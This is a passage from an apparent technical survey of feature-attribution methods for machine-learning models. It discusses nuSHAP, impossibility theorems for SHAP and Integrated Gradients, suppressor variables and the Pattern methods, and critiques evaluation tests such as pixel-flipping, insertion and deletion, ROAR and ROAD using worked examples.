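In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a different measure based on listing all the explanations of a prediction, which is hard for complex models. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same group, attributes the problems to SHAP's value function rather than Shapley's formula, so it keeps the formula but replaces the value function. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a database theory paper from outside the group, suggests that its own family of measures could also address the drawbacks of SHAP scores.

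In the new value function that Létoffé and colleagues describe, a coalition has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. For f at (1,1,1), only {x1, x2} and the full set have value 1, so the corrected scores are 1/2 for x1, 1/2 for x2 and 0 for x3. In the two-feature model, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

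The group requires this agreement, among other properties, of a value function for explanation, which in effect adds an axiom that ties the scores to the "keep" reading of relevance. One drawback is that the map cannot show evidence against a decision, because adding a feature can never destroy a guarantee and so no score can be negative. Another is that a coalition that preserves the decision in 99% of cases gets the same value as one that never does. For photographs, where a guarantee may require most of the picture, this could make the map almost useless. In the extreme case where only the complete image guarantees the class, each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit gets a score of 1/784.

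The group's software, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling orderings of the features. Because guarantees are hard to check for complex models, it can also limit its search for counterexamples to a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This makes the check fast, but its reliability depends on the sample. For example, if no other patient in the data has exactly the same blood pressure, blood pressure alone passes the test because the sample contains no possible counterexample.

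Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three features. They report "essentially no correlation" between the tools, but the average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data and about 0.7 for another small tree. It was only 0.05 to 0.08 for a boosted-tree model and 0.00 for a neural network that recognizes digits. The tools clearly disagree about large models, but this doesn't show which is right, because each estimates a different quantity. In his July 2026 conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva still presented nuSHAP as the successor to SHAP.

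### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues also ask whether people can learn what they want to know from the scores, but they start from the change reading. Someone denied a loan may want to know whether a higher income would raise the model's score. A radiologist may want to know whether a model's output depends on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. Both questions are about how the output changes when a feature moves a limited distance δ from its current value.

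Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness here means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. Linearity, a weaker condition than Shapley's, means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone.

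The theorem also requires the baseline to put some weight outside the neighbourhood around the input, as a black image or a varied training set normally does. The model class must be able to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

An example with one feature shows why the scores fail. Let the input be 0.5 and the baseline 0. One model returns the feature itself, so its output rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input. Another model's output rises from 0 to 0.7 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls, passing through 0.5 at the input. Completeness requires both scores to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Yet a small increase in the feature from 0.5 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and nobody can tell the models apart from the score alone. Bilodeau and colleagues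 prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of statistical testing. Suppose a user has to decide from the map whether the model's output increases or decreases. Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising an increasing model, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognising a decreasing one. A user who ignores the map and answers "decreasing" with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which add up to 1. They call this random guessing. If the method is complete and linear, no rule for reading the map can raise the sum above 1.

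For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient perfectly distinguishes models that respond to the feature from models that barely do. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee, because they depend on what the model does at a baseline that may be far from the input.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average. They take models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with n at least 2, and draw a from a bell curve centered at 0. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline distribution, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope in more than a quarter but fewer than half of the models.

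### The experiments

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets contained tabular data, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three contained images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. This gave them correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. They checked how well each method's scores predicted these answers.

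SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) were sometimes much better, but not reliably. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing, but this result is harder to interpret because the questions concerned single pixels, and changing one pixel slightly has little effect on most networks. Few people use a heatmap to learn about one pixel, so testing whole regions would have been closer to practice.

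Once the question is this precise, we can also answer it without a relevance map. We change the feature, run the model again and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random evaluations make the error as small as we like, provided there is a known limit L on how steeply the output can change. To detect a change in output of size ε within a distance δ, n evaluations have a sensitivity of

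1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, five evaluations would detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one feature about 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially when several features may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. This is feasible for one X-ray, but the method is no use for a question about thousands of pixels at once.

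### What remains possible

The main theorem shows that satisfying the axioms, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, isn't enough to reveal how the model behaves near an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly summarises the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem doesn't cover every case. For linear models, the scores identify the local behaviour. Someone who knows that the training procedure produces only fairly simple models might also infer more from a map than the theorem allows, because the worst-case models would not occur. Bilodeau and colleagues concede this, but they found little sign of such an advantage in the networks they trained. The theorem doesn't apply when the baseline lies entirely within the neighbourhood, because this violates one of its assumptions. It also doesn't apply to methods that give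 up completeness, such as the gradient, or to the corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues, which add up to 1 whatever the model's output. Falling outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that these methods work.

Shapley values answer the question of how to divide the difference between this output and the average output, and the theorems don't show that this answer is wrong. For f, the division of 3/8 into 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24 is correct for anyone who accepts the axioms and the fair-coin assumption. But a loan applicant who wants to know whether to earn more is asking a different question, and the axioms provide no way to answer it from the division.

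## Does relevance depend on the data as well as on the model?

The criteria discussed so far concern the network's function and use data, if at all, only to choose replacement values for missing features. Haufe and colleagues argue that such criteria aren't enough for most of what people want from a relevance map. They propose the statistical association property. A method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is statistically associated with the target, the real outcome the model learned to predict. Two quantities are associated if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other.

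This is a weak requirement. A map that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies it, and so does a map that marks every associated feature, including those the network ignores. The property also imposes the same constraints at every input, because association is defined over the data as a whole. If the features of the Boolean function f are fair coins and the target is f's output, all three features are associated with the target. The property therefore permits any scores at (1,1,1) and doesn't settle the dispute about x3. It matters only when a model uses a feature that carries no information about the target.

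### A feature that helps without being informative

Suppose an instrument is meant to measure Y, but interference X2 distorts its reading to X1 = Y − X2. A second sensor records the interference, which is independent of Y. The best linear model adds the two readings and recovers Y exactly. If Y = 1 and X2 = 3, the instrument shows −2, and the model outputs −2 + 3 = 1. X2 alone gives no information about Y, but without it we would have only the distorted reading of −2.

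Statisticians call X2 a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to detect unusual blood pressure, although age alone carries no information about the disease.

X2 is relevant under definitions based on sufficiency. Neither feature's value alone guarantees the output, so X2 belongs to the only abductive explanation and to the smallest set with zero distortion. Under the statistical association property, however, a map must not mark X2 as relevant.

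Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a noisier version. The target is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X1 is the target plus noise with standard deviation s1, X2 is pure noise with standard deviation s2, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear classifier has the weights

w1 = α and w2 = −α · c · s1/s2, where α = 1/√(1 + (c · s1/s2)²)

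The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The term c · s1/s2 is the slope of the best linear prediction of X1's noise from X2, so the classifier subtracts the predicted noise from X1.

With c = −0.8, s1² = 1 and s2² = 0.15, the weights are 0.44 for X1 and 0.90 for X2. The uninformative feature, X2, has twice the weight of the informative one because it improves the classifier's accuracy when combined with X1. Accuracy is about 95% with both features, 84% with X1 alone and 50% with X2 alone.

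### Is the property necessary?

Haufe and colleagues consider what would happen if people used a map that marks suppressors. A doctor who knows that a disease doesn't depend on age might reject a good model because its map marks age. A hiring model that gives weight to applicants' sex may be favouring one sex or removing a sex-related distortion from another feature, and the map doesn't show which. A scientist using such a map to look for unknown risk factors for a disease could waste an experiment on a feature unrelated to it.

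People also use explanations to decide what to change. For the two sensors, the nearest input with a score of 0 is (−2.5, 2.5), so a counterfactual explanation would recommend lowering both readings by 0.5. Reducing the actual interference would not affect Y. It would not affect the model's output either, because X1 would rise by as much as X2 fell. The output changes only if someone edits the recorded value of X2 and leaves X1 alone.

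Haufe and colleagues conclude that checking models, scientific discovery and finding targets for intervention all require the association property, but they don't claim that it is sufficient. The watermark in the horse pictures was associated with the class, so a map can mark it and still have the property, but the user can't tell from this that the watermark is a shortcut. A symptom is also associated with its disease, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

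Even calling the association property "necessary" seems too strong when the goal is to check a model. If the second sensor failed and reported 0, the model's output would drop from 1 to −2. An engineer would want to know about this dependence in advance, but a map with the association property would not show it. The property is necessary if we want to infer from a map that a feature is informative, but people also check models for other things.

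### Which methods mark suppressors

For the two sensors, we can work out the scores by hand. If Y and X2 are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores at (−2, 3) are:

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | 1 | 1 |
| gradient × input | −2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley values, marginal value function | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley values, conditional value function | 0 | 1 |
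| Pattern (explained below) | 1 | 0 |

The conditional Shapley values are the most surprising, because they take the correlation between the features into account and still give all the credit to the uninformative one. Learning X1 = −2 first lowers the expected output from 0 to −1, and learning it after X2 raises it from 0 to 1, so the average contribution of X1 is 0. Learning X2 first changes nothing, but learning it second adds 2, so its average contribution is 1.

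Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for many methods on the noisy example. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, and LIME approximately reproduces them, so both methods mark X2 whenever the noises are correlated. Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and both kinds of SHAP also mark it. X2's Shapley value is zero under one unusual value function, which multiplies each feature's weight by its correlation with the target. Haufe and colleagues add LRP to the list, citing a 2018 analysis by Kindermans and colleagues.

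These results for a linear model with two features are enough to show that the methods lack the property in general. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports an earlier simulation with 64 features, in which SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and Anchor, among others, failed to reject suppressors.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but according to the 2021 paper, their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly independent of the target. If X2 had even a tiny association with Y, a map could give X2 any score without violating the property.

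### Why removal tests reward these methods

At (−2, 3), replacing X2 with its mean of 0 lowers the score from 1 to −2, while replacing X1 with 0 raises it to 3. In pixel-flipping and similar tests, a map does better if removing its top-ranked features lowers the score, so a map that ranks X2 first would do better than one that ranks X1 first.

Removing X2 also increases the model's error on average over the data. Wilming and colleagues model removal in the noisy example by setting a feature's weight to zero, and find that removing X2 increases the mean squared error by α²c²s1², which is positive whenever the noises are correlated. Shuffling the values of X2 among the examples, as in permutation importance, increases the error by twice as much.

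Retraining the model after removing features, as some tests do, doesn't help here. With the weights of 0.44 and 0.90, accuracy falls from 95% to 84% whether we delete X2 from the existing classifier or train a new one without it, because neither classifier can cancel the noise without X2.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that such tests share the limitations of the methods they evaluate, but the tests do correctly detect that the model needs X2. A good result is not evidence that the map has found informative features.

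### The Pattern methods

Haufe and other researchers introduced the original Pattern method for linear models in 2014. Instead of reporting the weight of a feature, it reports the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the two-sensor example, the output equals Y, which has covariance 1 with X1 and 0 with X2. In the noisy example, the classifier subtracts exactly the part of the noise that X2 can predict. The result is uncorrelated with X2, so X2 again gets zero.

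This result depends on the model being the best possible. Suppose a model ignores X2 and outputs X1. The covariance between X2 and this output is −1, so Pattern marks X2 as relevant even though the model doesn't use it and it is independent of the target. If the model gave X2 a weight of 0.8, the covariance would be −0.2. Pattern measures how much of the noise is left in the output, which falls to zero only when the model uses X2 fully. This could be useful for finding badly corrected noise, but most people would expect a relevance score to measure nearly the opposite.

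In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues proposed PatternAttribution, which connects this idea with deep Taylor decomposition, where the choice of root point had been arbitrary. They estimate the noise from the data and use it as the root. At (−2, 3), the noise is (−3, 3), which is a root because the model outputs 0 there. The decomposition gives X1 a score of −2 − (−3) = 1 and X2 a score of 3 − 3 = 0. With (0, 0) as the root, the scores would have been −2 and 3.

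PatternAttribution did poorly on non-linear problems with suppressors, according to Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. (PatternGAM, another recent extension, is for models that add up separate functions of each feature.) Their own method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

1. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model with weights w near the input.
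2. Apply this linear model to real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.
3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's outputs, divided by the variance of those outputs plus a small constant for stability.

The last step uses the linear model's outputs rather than the true labels, because using the labels would explain the task instead of the model.

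Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate PatternLocal with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a noise variable d. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the label depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. Their derivation, which uses covariances from the whole dataset, gives the suppressor x3 a score of exactly zero whatever the neighbourhood's width. But in a narrow, bell-shaped neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated across the weighted examples, so PatternLocal returns nearly the same pattern of weights as LIME, including the weight on x3. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to contain the correlation that the method is supposed to correct.

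On images where the correct explanation was planted in advance, PatternLocal mostly beat the other explanation methods, though simple edge detectors matched or beat it on one task. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against known correct explanations, which users with real data don't have. They also say that PatternLocal needs representative training data near the input, and features that mean roughly the same thing in every example. Brain scans taken from a standard angle have such consistent features, but ordinary photographs often don't.

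### Features that are informative only together

In the PatternLocal example, x1 and x2 are each independent of the label, just like x3. Knowing s1 + d doesn't help unless we also know something about s2. PatternLocal still marks x1 and x2, which seems right, even though it violates the association property as Haufe and colleagues word it.

In an even simpler case, Y and X2 are independent fair coins, and X1 equals Y if X2 is 0 and the opposite of Y if X2 is 1. Each feature by itself is independent of Y, but together they determine it. A map that satisfies the property can't mark either feature. Haufe and colleagues give a disease that depends on an interaction among unknown genes as an example of what scientists hope to discover. If two genes interacted like these coins, a map that satisfies the property would have to omit both.

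One possible repair is to let a map mark any feature that belongs to a smallest group of features jointly associated with the target. This would admit x1 and x2 but not x3, and it would admit both features in the coin example. It would still exclude the interference from the two sensors. Wilming and colleagues call their one-feature definition tentative and leave interactions to future work.

### True to the model or true to the data?

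The obvious reply to Haufe and colleagues is that a relevance map should explain the model, and the model uses X2. A map that omits X2 misdescribes the model, regardless of how X2 relates to Y.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss a similar conflict between the marginal and conditional value functions for Shapley values, and argue that neither is better in general. The marginal function is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, while the conditional function is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among correlated features.

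Their example for the first is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal values. But this had to happen with their logistic regression model, because a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the model's log odds when the feature moves to its average. The experiment shows what the marginal values are useful for, but it is not independent evidence that they are correct. It also measures only the model's prediction, and an applicant who changed a suppressor in real life might be no more likely to repay.

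Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. For this model, conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. A linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes recovered about as many with marginal values. Training it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

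Being "true to the data" in this sense doesn't guarantee the association property, since the conditional values for the two sensors were 1 for X2 and 0 for X1. Spreading credit among correlated features helps scientists find genes that a model missed, but it can also give credit to noise correlated with an informative feature.

Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI". Haufe and colleagues disagree about most applications, but they accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and for that purpose a map should mark X2.

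### A definition based on the data distribution

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, also use the data, but in a different way. Under their definition, a score should measure how much a feature's value influenced the prediction, and it is valid only if the data distribution supports it. A method must therefore use only real, unmodified examples. LIME fails this requirement because it perturbs the input, and the usual versions of SHAP fail it because they combine values from different examples. A version of SHAP that retrains the classifier on every subset of features meets the requirement, but it is far too slow, and the retrained classifiers are not the one the user wanted to understand.

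Feature attribution had formal problem definitions before Li and Ting's, including the rate-distortion definition and abductive explanations, although Li and Ting write that it had none. Their definition is less specific than those because it restricts the data a method may use but does not determine the scores.

Li and Ting accept two methods that disagree about X2. DLIME fits a linear model to a cluster of real examples near the input. If the classifier's score depends linearly on X1 + X2 in that cluster, X2 gets the same weight as X1. Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, compares how common a feature's value is among examples that the classifier puts in the predicted class with how common it is among all other examples. If the classifier predicts whether X1 + X2 is positive, values of X2 are equally common in both groups, so X2 gets zero. DFAX would also give zero to both coins, since it considers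 one feature at a time.

### When precise criteria disagree

The sufficiency definitions and the association property give definite but opposite answers about X2, and both answers are calculated correctly. They differ because the sufficiency definitions concern what the model needs to produce its output, while the association property concerns what can be learned about the world from the feature. As with the dispute about x3, further study of the model won't settle the disagreement, and here more data won't either.

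Precise definitions clarify the disagreement, but they don't determine which criterion to adopt. An engineer who wants to save money by unplugging the second sensor needs to know whether the model uses it. A scientist looking for something that predicts Y needs to know which variables are related to Y in the data.

Sometimes it is best to report both. We know from the weight of 1 that the model uses X2, and from the absence of any association that X2 is not informative by itself. Together they suggest that the model uses X2 to correct another feature, which we couldn't infer from either number alone. This is only a suggestion, because features that are informative only in combination, like the coins, produce the same result.

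## What do numerical comparisons between methods measure?

Researchers have also compared relevance maps without first defining relevance. They change the features a map ranks highest, run the network again and measure how much the classifier score changes. Most such tests derive from pixel-flipping, which Bach and colleagues used in the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. Their images had binary pixels, so they could switch each pixel to its opposite value, starting with the one the map ranked highest.

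### Pixel-flipping with regions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs, where pixels have no opposite value. It works like this:

1. Divide the picture into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the regions by their relevance.
2. Replace every pixel in the top region with a random colour and record the new classifier score.
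3. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones scrambled, and continue for L regions.

If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k replacements, the result for one picture is

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ), summed from k = 0 to L

and the final figure is the average over all test pictures. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". It is large if the score falls early, and it depends only on the order of the regions, not on the size of their relevance scores.

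For the Boolean function f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) at (1,1,1), we can compute the AOPC by treating each feature as a region and replacing its value with a fair coin flip. In the order x1, x2, x3, the expected score goes from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 5/8, so the AOPC is (0 + 1/2 + 3/4 + 3/8)/4, or about 0.41. In the order x3, x1, x2, it is only about 0.16. These are the highest and lowest values that any order gives. The Shapley values for the baseline (0,0,0) were 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, so the same map gets the highest possible AOPC if we sort its scores with their signs, and the lowest if we sort them by absolute value.

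Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. They scrambled 100 regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. They compared three settings of LRP with a random order, a gradient map and deconvolution, an older method that passes the output back through the network and discards negative values along the way.

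Samek and colleagues found that LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. On SUN397 the gradient map did worse than the random order. They plot these results as curves and use a table for the heatmaps' file sizes, which averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes for LRP, 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for the gradient. They count small files in LRP's favour because they think a good heatmap should be sparse and non-random. This is a preference about how maps look, much like the preference for less diffuse maps that guided the choice between LRP's rules.

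Samek and his co-authors, who had all helped to invent LRP, argue that the test doesn't favour it artificially, since nothing in the procedure refers to conservation. That seems right, but the gradient map was at a disadvantage. It combined the slopes for red, green and blue into one positive number, so a region that counted against the class could rank as high as one that counted for it. They also say that the gradient targets a slightly different problem. LRP was better at finding regions whose destruction lowers the score, but that doesn't make the gradient a bad measure of sensitivity to small changes.

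In an appendix, they compared four ways of replacing image regions on SUN397: uniform random colours, random colours that match the statistics of natural images, the average colour at each location, and a blur. For each one, they replaced regions from the top of the ranking down and from the bottom up, then measured the gap between the two score curves. Both kinds of random colour gave a much larger gap than the average colour or the blur, which disrupted the network less. But a large gap is evidence of a good replacement only if the ranking is roughly right, and they used LRP maps for all of these rankings. So the appendix doesn't show whether LRP would have kept its lead with a different replacement.

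### The comparison of 2019

Macdonald and colleagues ran their test in the opposite direction, restoring features to a random signal and measuring the average distortion over many such signals. For the Boolean function at (1,1,1), restoring x1 and then x2 reduces the distortion from 3/16 to 1/8 and then to 0. Restoring x3 first increases it from 3/16 to 3/8.

They used greyscale images of handwritten digits from MNIST and colour photographs from STL-10. The networks classified 99% of the MNIST test images and 93.5% of the STL-10 test images correctly. They took 50 test images from each dataset, five per class, and averaged over 512 random signals for each digit and 64 for each photograph. They compared two variants of their own method with LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, gradient sensitivity, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME.

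On MNIST, distortion fell fastest for the new method. On STL-10, it fell fastest only while few pixels were fixed, and other methods reached lower distortion as more were fixed. Macdonald and colleagues had expected this, because their method gives high scores to only a few pixels and isn't designed for large sets. The handling of ties probably contributed, because their solver can set scores to exactly zero and the test fixes tied pixels in random order. A sparse map therefore doesn't rank the pixels that remain after those with positive scores are fixed.

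This test estimates the quantity that the new method was built to minimise, so it is a good check of the solver. The solver relied on a Gaussian approximation and on pixels blended with noise, while the test uses sampled signals and fully restored pixels, so a bad approximation would have shown up as high distortion. The test also provides distortion measurements for the older methods, whose developers had no reason to make them. But LRP was never meant to minimise distortion, so its higher distortion doesn't show that its scores are wrong. The results also don't establish that relevance means preserving the score under Gaussian noise.

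### Two sensible tests can disagree

Most later work uses two scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018. With N features and a fixed baseline, they are

deletion = 1/N · Σ f(the input with its top k features set to the baseline)

insertion = 1/N · Σ f(the baseline with the input's top k features restored)

where both sums run from k = 1 to N. A good map should have low deletion and high insertion. Deletion is pixel-flipping with a fixed replacement, and insertion resembles the 2019 test, except that it tracks the score instead of the distortion.

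It seems natural that the features that restore a decision fastest should also be the ones whose removal destroys it fastest. A function with four features shows that this is false. Let

g = (a AND b) OR (c AND d)

with all four inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Here is what happens for two rankings:

| Order | Output after 1, 2, 3, 4 insertions | Insertion | Output after 1, 2, 3, 4 deletions | Deletion |
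|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3/4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| a, c, b, d | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |

The order a, b, c, d restores the output after two insertions but destroys it only after three deletions. The order a, c, b, d restores it after three insertions and destroys it after two deletions. No order is best at both, because the first two features must come from the same pair to restore the output in two steps, but from different pairs to destroy it in two. Insertion here corresponds to the keep reading of relevance, and deletion corresponds to the change reading with several features changing together.

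Combining the two scores doesn't help either, because insertion minus deletion, a common summary, is 1/4 for both orders. Nor do Shapley values, since all four features play the same part in g and get 1/4 each, so the test has to break the tie. If it does so at random, a third of the orders produced from the same map do well at insertion and the rest do well at deletion.

### Unnatural inputs

All these tests run the network on unrealistic pictures. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give an example from aerial and satellite imaging. A network gave a picture a score of 0.90 for "agricultural land". When they painted a rectangle of the farmland black, the score rose to 0.99. The fields that remained visible may explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose. With most of the picture black, the score was still 0.38.

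In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way got 63.53% right. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network couldn't use it because it had never seen such pictures. A steep fall in accuracy in a deletion test may therefore have little to do with which pixels the map marked as relevant.

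Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a relevance map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should make accuracy fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, training 1,350 networks in total. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random.

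### What retraining changes

ROAR evaluates a map of one network by training another. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them. A map that highlights that pixel is correct on the change reading, but after that pixel is removed, a retrained network will use the other one, and accuracy won't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone.

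They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. They consider the worst ranking to be one that puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these twelve, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative features.

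The formula for their data allows another interpretation. All 16 features contain the same noise, so a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the other four. The 12 are suppressor variables, like the second sensor in the earlier example. The original model depends on them, and the test without retraining correctly detected this. A retrained model doesn't need them, because the four informative features contain the noise in different proportions and the model can combine them to cancel it. Retraining therefore tests what a new network could learn from the remaining pixels rather than what the original network uses.

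ROAR can also give a good map a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR replaces it with a patch of uniform colour. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly.

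They express this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the list of removed pixels) and x' the picture after removal. Then

I(x'; C) = I(C; x' | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x')

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the quantity the test is supposed to measure, the information in the remaining pixel values once we know the mask. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the last is the part of that information that can't be recovered from the picture. In the left-right task with the object removed, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1. If the patch is plainly visible, the last term is 0, so the total is 1 bit and a network can classify every picture correctly. If nobody could see where the patch is, the last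 term would be 1 and the total would correctly be 0.

The leak lowers a good map's score when researchers remove the top-ranked pixels first, because accuracy should then fall, and raises it when they remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, because accuracy should then stay high. This is one reason the two removal orders often rank methods differently. Rong and colleagues found that the two orders disagreed on how Integrated Gradients ranks against two of its smoothed variants.

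Their own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to see. They report that the two removal orders then agree much better, and that retraining no longer changes the results significantly. Skipping retraining reduces computation by up to 99%.

ROAD doesn't correct another of ROAR's biases, a tendency to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), GradCAM and another method with smooth maps scored slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, in a ROAR comparison on small photographs. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred InputIBA's maps, it matched the other two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examines this more systematically and finds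 that blurring a map improves its result in most comparisons, with ROAD as well as ROAR. The blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about the network, and the improvement must come from something else. The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels are similar. When a test removes scattered pixels, their neighbours still supply most of the lost information, but when it removes a solid block, as a smooth map tends to make it do, most of those neighbours are removed too.

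### How the baseline changes the ranking

Deletion and insertion without retraining are still the most popular tests, and their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 and scored them with 11 replacements, or baselines, including black, the mean colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. They tested more than 15 methods, and the deletion ranking changed substantially from one baseline to another. Anyone who wanted a particular method to rank first could have looked for a baseline that favoured it. Kakati and Puhan's mixed results with two baselines are a smaller example of this dependence on the baseline.

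The problem doesn't require a deep network. Take the earlier model 3x1 + x2 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, where the gradient ranks x1 first and gradient × input ranks x2 first. The score starts at 2, and these are its average values as the test removes one feature and then the other:

| What the test does to a removed feature | x1 removed first | x2 removed first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| sets it to 0 | 2, then 0 | 0, then 0 | x2 first |
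| subtracts a random amount between 0 and 1 | 0.5, then 0 | 1.5, then 0 | x1 first |
| adds a random amount between 0 and 1 | 3.5, then 4 | 2.5, then 4 | x2 first |

Picard and colleagues prove that for any linear model and a baseline of 0, gradient × input gives the best possible deletion score, as do Integrated Gradients and two methods that hide parts of the input. They also claim that the plain gradient is best when the baseline adds noise between 0 and 1. That proof reverses an inequality, since adding a positive amount raises the model's output most where the weight is largest. The gradient is best if the test subtracts the noise instead. The error doesn't affect their main point, which is that the choice of baseline determines the quantity a map has to rank features by. This quantity is the weight times the feature's value when features are set to zero, and the weight alone when they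 are shifted by noise.

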